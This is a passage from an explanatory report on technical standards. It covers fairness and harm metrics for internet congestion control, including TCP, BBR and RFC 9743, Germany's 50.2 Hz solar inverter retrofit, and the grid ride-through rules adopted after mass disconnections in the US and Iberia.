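TCP-friendliness applies to each connection separately, which leaves open the loophole Floyd saw in browsers. If one household runs ten TCP-friendly downloads and its neighbour runs one over a shared 11 Mbps link, the first household will get 10 Mbps and the neighbour 1 Mbps, and every flow will pass Floyd and Fall's first test. Bob Briscoe made this objection in 2007 in *Flow rate fairness: dismantling a religion*. According to the summary in *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric* (Islam, Hiorth and colleagues, 2022), he considers equal rates between flows a peculiar and not very useful kind of fairness, and thinks a sound definition would concern the costs that each economic entity imposes.

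Floyd had already conceded part of this. She guessed that all traffic between one pair of computers was often a better unit than a single connection, and called the choice partly a question of policy. Nobody has settled that question, and Islam and colleagues noted that researchers still judged new algorithms by flow-rate fairness about fifteen years after Briscoe's article. His alternative would require somebody to identify the economic entity behind each packet, which is much harder than counting packets.

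One could also argue that operators' queues already decide the shares, so the sender's algorithm matters less than all this assumes. A router can give each flow its own queue and serve the queues in turn. When Floyd and Fall simulated this with three TCP flows and one UDP flow, the UDP flow got about a quarter of the link however fast it sent. Illick and colleagues add that commercial agreements between internet providers and content companies often depart from any general principle of fairness.

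This argument is sound where operators do separate the traffic, but separate queues can make the shares equal without making the traffic useful. Floyd and Fall also simulated one TCP flow and three UDP flows that had to cross the narrow final link. With a single queue, useful traffic fell to 10 per cent of normal. With separate queues it reached only 35 per cent, because each UDP flow still received its quarter of the shared link and then lost most of its packets further on. The designer of an algorithm for general use also cannot count on separate queues being there. Philip and colleagues' testbed had one shared queue, so its results apply to places where nothing keeps the flows apart, but they do not show how common such places are.

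### Harm

By 2019 designers were releasing new algorithms without an agreed way to judge them. Many reported Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all flows get the same throughput and falls towards 0 as the shares become less equal. In *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the index ignores which flow gets less. If an old and a new algorithm share 100 Mbps and one gets 90 while the other gets 10, the index is 0.61 either way, but existing users would complain only if the new algorithm got the 90 Mbps. Ware and colleagues also rejected the TCP-friendly formula as a standard, because it would oblige every new algorithm to copy Reno's weakness on fast links.

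They proposed measuring harm, by which they meant how much worse an existing connection performs once the new one arrives. If x is its performance alone and y its performance in competition, then

- harm = (x − y)/x for quantities where more is better, such as throughput
- harm = (y − x)/y for quantities where less is better, such as delay

In their example, Alice is on a video call that gets 15 Mbps with a delay of 40 milliseconds. When her roommate Charlie starts a large download, the call drops to 10 Mbps and its delay rises to 50 milliseconds. The download therefore causes a throughput harm of 0.33 and a latency harm of 0.2. Variation in the delay also rises from 10 to 15 milliseconds, a harm of 0.33.

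Some harm is unavoidable when people share a link, so the measure needs a threshold. Ware and colleagues proposed that a new algorithm is acceptable if it harms an existing one no more than the existing one harms itself. They then compared ways of making this principle exact. Suppose the established algorithm gives large transfers 75 per cent of a link and small transfers 25 per cent when the two compete.

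- Worst-case bounded harm lets the newcomer do as much damage as any existing traffic does in any situation. One rare and terrible case would then excuse terrible behaviour everywhere.
- Equivalent bounded harm compares like with like. A small transfer using the new algorithm could take no more than 25 per cent from a large one, which would preserve the old unfairness for good.
- Symmetric bounded harm lets the small transfer do as much harm as it would receive, here up to 75 per cent. Ware and colleagues preferred this version, though they thought it needed refining.

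They left open how widely people must use an old algorithm for it to deserve protection, and whether anyone should enforce the threshold.

### Does harm add anything?

Harm takes more work to measure than fairness because it needs a second experiment, in which the old algorithm competes with itself. To find out whether the extra work was worthwhile, Islam and colleagues ran pairs of connections for five minutes each at speeds from 10 to 100 Mbps and round-trip times from 10 to 100 milliseconds.

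For the throughput of Reno against CUBIC, the distributions of harm and fairness almost coincided, because two Reno connections share a link nearly equally and the baseline for harm is therefore close to perfect fairness. Harm was more informative about delay, showing that CUBIC damaged Reno's delay more than its throughput. The two measures also differed when BBR competed with CUBIC, because two CUBIC connections do not share a link evenly.

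CUBIC had displaced Reno without a meltdown, so Islam and colleagues used its effect on Reno as a yardstick for BBR's effect on CUBIC. On fast, long paths, BBR took at least 1.6 times more from CUBIC than CUBIC took from Reno in half the cases, and at least twice more in 38 per cent. They identified their version as BBRv2, which they took to be the one in the Linux kernel. Ware and colleagues' 2026 paper describes the kernel's version as BBRv1, so it is not certain which version the figures belong to. Islam and colleagues concluded in favour of harm as the test, despite its drawbacks.

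### The 2026 tools

Ware and colleagues presented a revised measure, relative harm, in August 2026 at SIGCOMM, the main academic conference on computer networks. Plain harm is hard to compare between experiments because it depends on the number of flows, even when they share capacity equally. Each existing flow should lose 25 per cent of its throughput when a fourth flow joins three, but 33 per cent when a third joins two. Relative harm subtracts the loss that equal sharing would cause. If one CUBIC flow drops from 100 to 20 Mbps when one BBR flow arrives, its harm is 0.8, equal sharing accounts for 0.5, and the relative harm is 0.3. A negative value means that the newcomer took less than an equal share.

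They also found that short experiments can make an algorithm look less harmful than it is. In one test, a CUBIC flow shared a 200 Mbps link with two BBRv3 flows. It averaged 22.7 Mbps over the full three minutes, but only 4.2 Mbps once the flows had settled. An equal share would have been about 67 Mbps. Their software therefore estimates when the flows have settled and calculates harm from that point.

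The outcome depends on the link's speed, delay and buffer size and on the number of flows. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Ware and colleagues used two tools to search them.

- Mahak, which another group had built, tests a small sample of settings and predicts the rest, choosing its next tests where its predictions are least certain. After sampling 4 per cent of the settings for long-running flows, its average error in relative harm was about 0.05. It did badly on short transfers, because it kept testing one small region.
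- HarmGen searches for the worst cases with a genetic algorithm. It begins with 60 random settings, keeps the half that cause the most harm, combines and randomly alters them to make new ones, and repeats until it has used up 300 experiments.

Ware and colleagues tested HarmGen on Reno and Westwood, an older algorithm that rarely does Reno much harm. Nearly all of HarmGen's hundred worst cases were worse than those from a random search of the same size. The researchers describe the results as comparable to a sweep of 3,500 experiments, which is slightly generous because HarmGen's harm values were typically 28 per cent lower. That is still a good result for a twelfth of the work.

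Mahak's predictions show that Google's corrections to BBR reduced harm more in some conditions than in others. In the region where BBRv1 harmed CUBIC most, at around 25 Mbps with a 10-millisecond round trip, BBRv3 did 81 per cent less harm. In one test in that region, with a longer round trip and a very small buffer, the relative harm from one BBR flow to five CUBIC flows fell from 0.68 with BBRv1 to 0.09 with BBRv3. On fast links with long delays, the two versions did about the same harm. BBRv3 also brought little improvement in some of the worst cases for short transfers, in which a long CUBIC connection recovers slowly after a few brief BBR connections finish.

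L4S, a newer design for low delay, puts its own traffic and ordinary traffic in separate but linked queues. The highest relative harm that HarmGen found from long flows using Prague, an algorithm made for L4S, was 0.26, compared with 0.81 for BBR. The separate queues probably helped, though Prague is also a gentler algorithm. Short CUBIC transfers could still slow a long Prague flow considerably.

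### The rule since 2025

In March 2025, the IETF published Duke and Fairhurst's RFC 9743, which replaced guidance from 2007 and made harm part of the norm. Reviewers should ask whether a new algorithm could harm flows that share its bottleneck more than the published standards do, in delay and packet loss as well as capacity.

The clearest requirement is protection against congestion collapse. When losses pass some threshold, a sender should either stop or enter what the document calls full backoff, which means cutting its rate to one packet per round trip and, if the congestion persists, waiting exponentially longer between packets. A sender with a 100-millisecond round trip that doubled its wait each time would go from ten packets a second to one every 1.6 seconds in four steps. The designer decides when full backoff begins and need not copy TCP's mechanism.

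The IETF's reviewers must see tests of the new algorithm competing with the standard ones, including Reno and CUBIC, and must consider whether it could starve other flows. They should also look at widely used algorithms that are not standards, which in practice includes BBR. But the document explicitly does not require strict friendliness to Reno or CUBIC. An algorithm with a significantly negative effect on standard traffic "might be suspect", and the reviewers weigh that with everything else. These criteria set no numerical limit, whereas Floyd and Fall had offered a formula.

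That makes the norm more realistic and harder to break. A fixed formula would have ruled out CUBIC, which has worked tolerably well for years, but designers can at least tell when they have violated a formula. Under the present rule, two groups of reviewers could reach different verdicts from the same measurements of BBRv3. Symmetric bounded harm, which might have supplied a numerical limit, is not in the text.

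The document also requires developers to seek experimental status for any general-use algorithm that lacks evidence from internet-scale deployment, and software should not make an experimental algorithm the default. If an algorithm has a record of safe use at that scale, its developers may apply directly for it to become a standard. A large company that controls its own servers can gather such a record without asking anybody, but a university group generally cannot. Duke and Fairhurst require each specification to state in its abstract whether the IETF considers the algorithm safe for the internet and where people should not use it. A search like HarmGen's could help identify those places.

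BBR is the current test of how much the review can change. Ware and colleagues, citing a November 2025 IETF presentation, write that BBRv3 has to coexist better with CUBIC before it can become a standard. Google's own sites were already running BBRv3.

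## Germany's 50.2 Hz shut-off rule for solar inverters

A grid code is the set of technical rules that equipment must meet to connect to a power grid. From 2005, the German rules required small generators to switch off if the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 Hz, and manufacturers built their products accordingly. This was dangerous because hundreds of thousands of compliant solar systems would have switched off at the same instant.

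### Frequency as a shared signal

Europe's alternating current completes about 50 cycles a second, a rate set by large power station generators that turn in step. When power stations and solar panels feed in more than customers use, the generators spin faster and the frequency rises. A shortage slows them and the frequency falls. Apart from differences that last a few seconds, the frequency is the same from Portugal to Poland, so any device can detect from its own connection whether the whole system has too much power or too little.

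Some power stations hold capacity in reserve and adjust their output as the grid's frequency changes, according to *Load-Frequency Control* (2004) by UCTE, the former association of continental Europe's high-voltage grid operators. The reserve is about 3 GW, enough to cover the sudden loss of two nuclear units that share a connection, and all of it is in use once the frequency is 0.2 Hz above or below 50 Hz. If the frequency falls to 49.0 Hz, automatic equipment starts load shedding, which means cutting off whole districts to protect the rest of the grid.

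### The rule of 2005 and 2006

Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network, the local wires that supply homes, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz, according to Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, explains that such limits are meant to protect people when a local branch loses its connection to the main grid. A solar system that keeps running can leave the branch's wires live. The frequency in a cut-off branch usually drifts away from 50 Hz, so a tight limit is an inexpensive way to detect the fault.

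The rule also seemed harmless to the wider grid. A frequency of 50.2 Hz means that there is too much power, so a generator that switches off helps a little, and in 2005 there were too few solar systems for their combined output to matter. By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity, some 70 per cent of it on the low-voltage network. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that around 9 GW of output could have been lost at once. Döring's worst case was 14 GW.

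If a failure leaves the grid with 2 GW too much power and the frequency reaches 50.2 Hz, losing 9 GW of solar power would leave the grid 7 GW short. The correction is in the right direction but 4.5 times as large as needed, like the gain of 1.2 that worked for one controller and failed for two. If the inverters all reconnect at once after the frequency recovers, they can push it back over the limit and shut down again, which DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* calls the yo-yo effect.

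DNV, a testing and certification company, points out that testing a single inverter could not have revealed this fault, and argues that testing an inverter connected to a simulated grid would have exposed it. That is probably true, though DNV has a commercial interest in such tests, and multiplying the number of installations by their average output would have been enough to reveal the problem. The German guideline of June 2008 for medium-voltage networks, which serve larger plants, already contained a gradual alternative to the abrupt shut-off. The shut-off rule for low-voltage networks stayed in force for another three years, while most new solar capacity was being connected to those networks.

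### How the frequency can reach 50.2 Hz

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double high-voltage line in northern Germany. It had planned to do so in the early hours of the next day and told neighbouring operators about the new time very late. The power shifted to other lines, one of which was already carrying almost as much as its protection equipment allowed. That line tripped, others followed, and the continental grid split into three parts.

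The western part was about 9 GW short of power, and more than 15 million households lost electricity. The north-eastern part, which included some of Germany, had a surplus. UCTE's *Final Report* describes a long period of high frequency there, made worse by wind turbines and other small plants that reconnected without coordination. Operators took 38 minutes to reconnect the three parts. Döring notes that the frequency in Germany reached 50.2 Hz both then and during the Italian blackout of 2003.

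The split happened at about ten at night, so it shows that the frequency can reach 50.2 Hz but not how solar systems would have affected the grid. In an area with a large power surplus, some of them would have helped by switching off. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018), a later study for the ministry, concluded that the shut-off could help or harm the grid in such a split, and that the effect is almost impossible to calculate beforehand.

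ENTSO-E analysed a smaller failure, the sudden loss of 2 GW of demand, which could happen if the cable from France to Britain failed while carrying exports. There was practically no risk of reaching 50.2 Hz if the frequency started at exactly 50 Hz, but the risk was real from 50.1 Hz, even at typical levels of demand. The frequency can reach 50.1 Hz without any incident. It was around that level at midday on 4 May 2012, and an earlier ENTSO-E paper records a rise from 50.05 to 50.16 Hz within half an hour on a December night in 2011.

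ENTSO-E then simulated the consequences, assuming low demand, full sunshine and completed retrofits in Germany and Italy. In the simulation, generators producing 6.3 GW switched off at 50.2 Hz. The frequency fell through 49.8, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz, where other small generators had their own limits. At 49.5 Hz more than 5 GW of further generation switched off, and only load shedding stopped the fall. ENTSO-E concluded that no more than 4.5 GW should disconnect at 50.2 Hz across continental Europe. That is more than the 3 GW reserve, presumably because the reserve plants have already lowered their output by the time the frequency reaches 50.2 Hz, and can raise it back to normal before they use the reserve.

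### Gradual reduction and staggered shut-off

The preferred remedy is frequency-dependent power reduction. Above 50.2 Hz, an inverter lowers its output by 40 per cent for every further hertz, and stops lowering it if the frequency stops rising. Engineers call this a 5 per cent droop, because a rise of 2.5 Hz, which is 5 per cent of 50 Hz, would bring the output to zero. At 50.3 Hz the reduction is 0.1 × 40 = 4 per cent, so 9 GW of solar power falls by 0.36 GW.

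The correction is also in proportion to what the rest of the grid can do. The reserve plants supply 3 GW over 0.2 Hz, or 15 GW per hertz. The solar systems would add 3.6 GW per hertz, starting at the frequency where the reserve runs out.

Many older inverters could not follow such a curve, but a technician could change their shut-off frequency. The second remedy therefore assigned inverters different shut-off frequencies, from 50.25 to 51.00 Hz in steps of 0.05 Hz. Each inverter still switched off all at once, but the fleet as a whole approximated a gradual response. The table shows how much of 9 GW would be lost under each arrangement if the capacity were spread evenly over the sixteen steps.

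| Frequency | Old rule | Gradual reduction | Staggered shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | 9 GW | 0 | 0 |
| 50.3 Hz | 9 GW | 0.36 GW | 1.1 GW |
| 50.5 Hz | 9 GW | 1.1 GW | 3.4 GW |
| 51.0 Hz | 9 GW | 2.9 GW | 9 GW |

Staggered shut-offs reduce output about three times as steeply as the gradual curve, so they are clearly second best. They also work only if somebody assigns the frequencies. If every installer had chosen 50.3 Hz, the inverters would still have shut off all at once, a tenth of a hertz higher.

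Both remedies also needed a reconnection rule to prevent the yo-yo effect. An inverter with a staggered setting had to wait at least 30 seconds after the frequency had fallen back to its own limit. Because the limits differed, the inverters would reconnect at different times. ENTSO-E later recommended that plants that reconnect automatically wait one to five minutes with the frequency between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz, then increase output by at most 20 per cent of maximum power per minute.

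### The retrofit

After the 2006 split, UCTE recommended that small generators, including those already in service, should meet the same frequency requirements as large ones. Germany took several years to act on this. New solar systems could use the revised settings from April 2011 and had to use them from January 2012.

The four German transmission operators, the solar industry association and the standards forum of VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, commissioned Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart to study the existing systems. The summary, *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), counted about 315,000 systems of more than 10 kW that had gone into service since September 2005, totaling about 9 GW. Technicians would have to visit most of them, because remote maintenance was generally possible only for much larger plants. The study planned for 8,500 to 11,000 visits a month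 for about three years, at a total cost of €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. It expected about a third of the retrofit to use the gradual curve and the rest to use staggered settings.

The government made the work compulsory in July 2012 through the System Stability Ordinance (SysStabV), which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012). For the low-voltage network, it set out the remedies in a fixed order:

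1. The inverter had to meet the new low-voltage standard, including the gradual curve.
2. If that would have meant replacing the inverter, it had to follow the curve from the medium-voltage guideline of 2008.
3. If that too would have meant a replacement, the inverter received a staggered shut-off frequency. The transmission operators determined the values, so that the shut-offs were spread evenly over the capacity in each control area.
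4. If even that was impossible without a new inverter, the system stayed as it was.

Local network operators were responsible for the work and hired qualified electricians or the inverter makers' own staff. Owners had to supply information about the inverter and let the technician in, or they could lose the guaranteed price for solar power. They paid nothing unless they insisted on a more expensive electrician. The network operators recovered half of their additional costs through network charges and, according to Döring, the rest from the levy that electricity customers paid for renewable energy. It seems fair that customers paid for the correction, since the owners had followed the rule and everybody on the grid benefited.

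The deadlines for upgrading systems were August 2013 for those above 100 kW, May 2014 for those above 30 kW and December 2014 for the rest. The programme fell behind. In 2014, after the May deadline had passed, pv magazine reported that technicians had upgraded only about half of some 400,000 systems. The Renewable Energies Agency blamed the number of parties involved: network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. In December 2014 ENTSO-E expected completion by the end of 2015 and thought it could take another year.

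Döring and colleagues reported in 2018 that the 50.2 Hz programme was complete. It had covered about 500,000 systems with 14.5 GW, including those on the medium-voltage network. On the low-voltage network, between 2.65 and 3.35 GW could still switch off at a dangerous frequency. ENTSO-E's limit for Germany was 3.16 GW, so it is unclear whether the country met it. They could not give a more exact figure because nobody had reliable information on the settings of some systems, and they recommended regular spot checks.

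ENTSO-E refused to weigh the cost of these measures against the probability of the danger, comparing them to a building's emergency stairs, which the builder must provide however unlikely a fire may be. Döring and colleagues thought ENTSO-E's worst case, low demand together with strong sunshine, was improbable, so they simulated every hour of a year. Losing 2 GW of demand at a starting frequency of 50.1 Hz pushed the frequency past 50.2 Hz in nearly 400 hours. All of those hours were at night, when at most 650 MW would have switched off, even though about 12 GW of capacity in continental Europe still had the old limit.

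The result weakens the case for retrofitting the last few gigawatts more than the case for the whole programme, which covered much more capacity. It also relies on demand and weather data for 2015 and assumes that inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines, is always proportional to the size of the system. That assumption becomes weaker as solar power displaces conventional plants around midday. When Döring and colleagues simulated low demand and strong sunshine together, the frequency fell below 49.5 Hz within 12 seconds.

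### The 49.5 Hz problem

Wind turbines, biomass plants, small hydroelectric plants and combined heat and power plants had a similar fault at low frequency. According to BMWi, 27 GW of this capacity would have switched off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. This is worse in principle than the 50.2 Hz rule, because power is already short when the frequency is low, and every plant that disconnects makes the shortage larger and the frequency lower. UCTE had observed the effect in 2006, when generators on local networks tripped in the western area and deepened its deficit.

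A 2015 amendment to the ordinance required these plants to stay connected from 47.5 to 50.2 Hz and gave them staggered upper limits between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz. This time the owners had to arrange the work themselves, normally within twelve months of a request from their network operator, and could be fined if they did not. They paid the first €7.50 per kilowatt and a quarter of anything above that. On a €10,000 bill, the owner of a 1,000 kW plant would have paid €8,125 and received €1,875 back.

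The programme covered about 19,600 plants with a total capacity of 47.6 GW. That exceeds the 27 GW at risk, probably because plants with suitable settings still had to prove that they had them. At the end of 2018, Döring and colleagues estimated that at most 1.2 GW of critical capacity remained in Germany, against an ENTSO-E limit of about 1.3 GW.

Germany could not solve the problem alone because the whole continent shares the same grid frequency. Only Germany and Italy had carried out retrofit programmes by then, while France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for old inverters to wear out. Using the settings in place at the end of 2017, Döring and colleagues simulated the loss of 3 GW of generation in each hour of a year, starting from 49.9 Hz. In 341 hours the frequency fell below 49.0 Hz, which would trigger load shedding. Retrofitting 3 GW of plants outside Germany that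 switched off between 49.5 and 49.8 Hz would have prevented all of these drops. An alternative was to hold an extra 1 GW of reserve in the critical periods.

### What European rules require now

Under a 2016 EU regulation, small new generators may disconnect automatically only when the frequency is below 47.5 Hz or above 51.5 Hz. Separate rules cover staying connected during voltage disturbances. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that gradual power reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped stabilise the frequency in some cases. The claim about stabilisation is the solar industry's account and includes no dates.

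The old inverters are leaving service slowly. They last 10 to 20 years, and Döring and colleagues expected the remaining critical capacity to shrink steadily between 2020 and 2030.

The gradual curve specifies how much an inverter reduces its output, but a large fleet that responds late can still overshoot. In 2018, the German transmission operators concluded that the rules needed exact timing requirements. The existing low-voltage standard allows a delay of up to 2 seconds before the response begins and 2 seconds for the change itself. German standard-setters are preparing rules for a much faster response when the frequency leaves its normal range.

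Winter, Schulz and colleagues, in *Lab-based Implementation and Verification of new LFSM requirements*, tested whether a commercially available inverter could meet the proposed limits. With its factory settings, the inverter began to respond after about 10 milliseconds and completed the change within 318 milliseconds. After they adjusted the settings, it stayed within the limits in all three runs. They tested only one type of inverter, so the result shows that manufacturers can comply, but grid simulations are still needed to assess the stability of a whole fleet.

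## Ride-through rules after mass disconnections in the United States and Spain

Voltage varies from place to place, unlike the frequency that triggered the German shut-off rule. When fire or a failed part short-circuits a high-voltage line, the voltage drops over a wide area until circuit breakers isolate the fault, usually within a tenth of a second. If plants switch off during the dip, the brief fault causes a shortage of power. Ride-through means staying connected and behaving as specified during such a disturbance.

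### How a ride-through curve works

A ride-through curve gives the minimum time a plant must stay connected at each depth of voltage dip. The current American curve is in PRC-029-1, *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. The table gives the curve's limits for solar plants and batteries, with voltage as a share of the normal value at the transformer that links the plant to the grid.

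| Voltage | Minimum time connected | What the plant must supply |
|---|---|---|
| above 1.20 | none | nothing; it may disconnect |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 1 second | current that supports the voltage |
| 1.05 to 1.10 | 30 minutes | normal output |
| 0.90 to 1.05 | no limit | normal output |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 6 seconds | current that supports the voltage |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 3 seconds | current that supports the voltage |
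| 0.25 to 0.50 | 1.2 seconds | current that supports the voltage |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.32 seconds | current that supports the voltage |
| below 0.10 | 0.32 seconds | nothing, if pausing avoids a trip |

Suppose a 100 MW solar plant is running at full output when a fault pulls the voltage down to 0.40 per unit for 0.1 seconds. The voltage then recovers to 0.80 for 2 seconds before rising to 0.95. The plant has to stay connected throughout, because the voltage spends less time at each level than the limits of 1.2 seconds at 0.40 and 6 seconds at 0.80.

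Because power is voltage times current, the plant has at most 40 per cent of its usual capacity during the deepest part of the dip if its inverters can carry no more than their normal full-load current. By default the standard gives priority to reactive power, which helps hold up the local voltage, so the plant may deliver very little real power for that tenth of a second. Once the voltage is back at 0.95, the plant has one second to restore its real power. If the voltage had fallen below 0.10, the inverters could have stopped feeding in current, but they would have had to resume within five cycles, or about 0.08 seconds, after it rose above that level.

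The time limits apply to the total over any ten seconds. Three half-second dips to 0.40 of nominal voltage total 1.5 seconds, so the plant may disconnect during the third. It may also disconnect after more than four dips or surges in ten seconds, however short. A plant may always stay connected outside the curve, and a misunderstanding of this point contributed to the first large American failure.

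### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in the Cajon Pass in southern California caused fifteen faults on high-voltage lines. One of them, at 11:45, lasted about 42 milliseconds and led to the loss of 1,178 MW of solar output. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes the loss to how the inverters responded to the fault, which had not itself cut off any solar plant.

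About 700 MW of generation disconnected because inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz, although the actual frequency of the 60 Hz grid never fell below 59.867 Hz. An inverter tracks the grid's voltage wave with a control called a phase-locked loop, and a fault can shift that wave abruptly. If the wave jumps back by 18 degrees, a frequency calculated over one cycle is 57 Hz, because the wave has completed only 342 of its 360 degrees. The same jump gives 59.7 Hz when the frequency is calculated over ten cycles. These inverters acted on almost instantaneous readings and tripped within 10 milliseconds.

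About 450 MW more entered momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays electrically connected but stops feeding in current while the voltage is below 0.9 or above 1.1 times its nominal value. The voltage recovered almost at once, but these inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. Protection against excess direct current tripped roughly another 100 MW. These figures are approximate because the grid operator's readings were seconds apart.

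The manufacturers had reasons to think that their settings were correct. A table in PRC-024-2, the standard then in force, had the words "instantaneous trip" beside frequencies of 57 Hz and below. NERC had meant that a plant could disconnect at those frequencies to protect itself, but manufacturers thought it had to. The standard also set a no-trip zone for voltage, but manufacturers and owners did not count momentary cessation as a trip, and some connection agreements expressly allowed plants to stop feeding in current during a fault.

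Certification made the problem worse. The American electrical code required solar developers to buy inverters that had passed the UL 1741 test, which drew on a standard for generators under 10 MW on local networks. The standard mainly addressed local branches cut off from the rest of the grid, the hazard behind the German rule. Many manufacturers then used its settings as the default for large plants.

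The manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency. Momentary cessation, in which inverters briefly pause their output, was harder to change. One manufacturer said that 40 per cent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement, and other manufacturers had gone out of business. NERC simulated a fault that pushed the voltage below 90 per cent of nominal at 7,200 MW of solar plants and concluded that paused inverters should return to full output within five seconds.

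### Odessa

On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas. Breakers cleared the fault within three cycles, but solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW of output. *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a joint report by NERC and Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, traced most of the loss to particular settings.

| Cause | Loss (MW) | What happened |
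|---|---|---|
| Loss of synchronism | 389 | One manufacturer's inverters tripped when the voltage wave shifted, with a threshold of about 10 degrees |
| Overvoltage at the inverter | 269 | Inverters tripped on spikes of a few milliseconds, which the averaged voltage in the standard smooths out |
| Slow recovery | 153 | Inverters paused, and a plant-wide controller then limited how fast they could return |
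| Overvoltage on plant cables | 147 | Relays had settings exactly on the edge of the no-trip zone |
| Low frequency | 69 | Inverters or relays acted on very brief measurements |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 | |

The updated standard, PRC-024-3, required owners to document that their voltage and frequency protection was set to trip only outside the no-trip zone. Auditors checked those documents, but nobody checked whether the plant stayed connected. The standard did not cover trips caused by a shift in the voltage wave. Some owners had also treated the no-trip curve as a recommended setting. The owner of the plant with the 147 MW loss could not say what its cable relays were protecting.

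NERC had published guidance on nearly all of these problems, and most owners knew of it but had not followed it. Several told investigators that their plants had "operated as designed", and the vast majority planned no changes. The manufacturer with the 10-degree trip had already disabled it in new products but removed it from installed inverters only when an owner asked. The evidence on overvoltage is the weakest, because only one plant had detailed recordings from individual inverters that tripped. In June 2022, another fault near Odessa caused a larger loss, including about 1,700 MW of solar output.

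### From guidance to binding standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2800, a voluntary standard for inverters on the high-voltage grid, in 2022. In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC, issued Order 901, directing NERC to write mandatory standards for inverter-based plants on data, modelling, grid studies and performance, and to submit them in three batches by November 2026. FERC pointed out that the industry had known of the problem since at least 2016.

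The performance standards grouped together in ESIG's *January 27 2026 Meeting Recap* (2026) respond to the gaps found at Odessa. PRC-028 requires plants to record disturbances, and PRC-030 requires owners to investigate unexpected losses of output. PRC-029, a performance-based requirement, sets the ride-through curve, prohibits momentary cessation except in the deepest voltage dips, and prohibits trips caused by losing track of the voltage wave.

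Industry voters rejected PRC-029 in a third ballot, and NERC held a technical conference before its board approved a fourth draft in October 2024. NERC borrowed the idea of a "must ride-through zone" from IEEE 2800. It dropped plans for stricter limits after companies objected. FERC approved the standard in July 2025. Its decision, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), records the remaining objections. The wind developer Ørsted wanted FERC to send the standard back, arguing that the standard could delay projects or lead to their cancellation. The Louisiana Public Service Commission argued that the exemptions favoured owners of old plants at the expense of reliability.

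Those exemptions cover only plants that are in service when the standard takes effect and that could not comply without replacing hardware. An owner who could comply by changing software or settings has to do so. Owners have twelve months to document the hardware limitation, and the exemption lasts until they replace the part responsible. Unlike the German retrofit of solar inverters, NERC's standard leaves the work and the cost to the owner.

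FERC wants the exemptions' effect on reliability assessed 18 months after the application period ends, which would be in spring 2029 on the original schedule. It also told NERC to consider exemptions for projects with long lead times, whose developers ordered equipment before the rules existed, and for some plants that connect through high-voltage direct-current lines, whose equipment could overheat. The consultancy TRC describes a limited exemption in the revised standard, PRC-029-2. The revision passed an industry ballot in July 2026 with 88 per cent approval, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), though the council voted against it. FERC still has to approve any change to a mandatory standard.

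PRC-029-1 began to apply to the design of large plants on 1 October 2026 and will apply to smaller ones from January 2027 or later, according to the vendor HSI's guide *Understanding NERC PRC-029-1 and PRC-030-1*. A plant does not have to prove its performance with data from real disturbances until it has installed the recorders required by PRC-028. Until then, auditors will depend largely on simulations and documented settings, the kind of evidence that failed to reveal the faults at Odessa. Enforcement may be lenient at first, since Texas RE directed companies in August 2026 to a NERC guide on enforcement discretion for PRC-029-1.

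### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours, according to Digital Substation. It was Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and European bodies, found no single cause.

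A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

Oscillations contributed indirectly to the blackout. Power and voltage had been swinging back and forth across the grid, and the French and Spanish operators damped the swings with a procedure they had already agreed. The procedure reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The operators had also disconnected reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. They had to switch reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in use.

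Voltage control was too weak to stop the rise. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant absorbs 10 units at 100 MW, it absorbs only 6 when its output falls to 60 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Some plants changed output so quickly that they affected voltage much as switching a piece of grid equipment would. Some conventional power stations were supposed to adjust to a reference value but absorbed less reactive power than that value required.

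Power plant disconnections turned the voltage rise into a collapse. Plants producing 355 MW tripped in Granada at 12:32:57, followed by 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 MW in several provinces a second later. Each trip left less capacity absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more trips. By 12:33:21 the Iberian grid had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding started as designed, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage because it lightens the load on the lines.

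The panel compared the equipment with its obligations, and the results were mixed.

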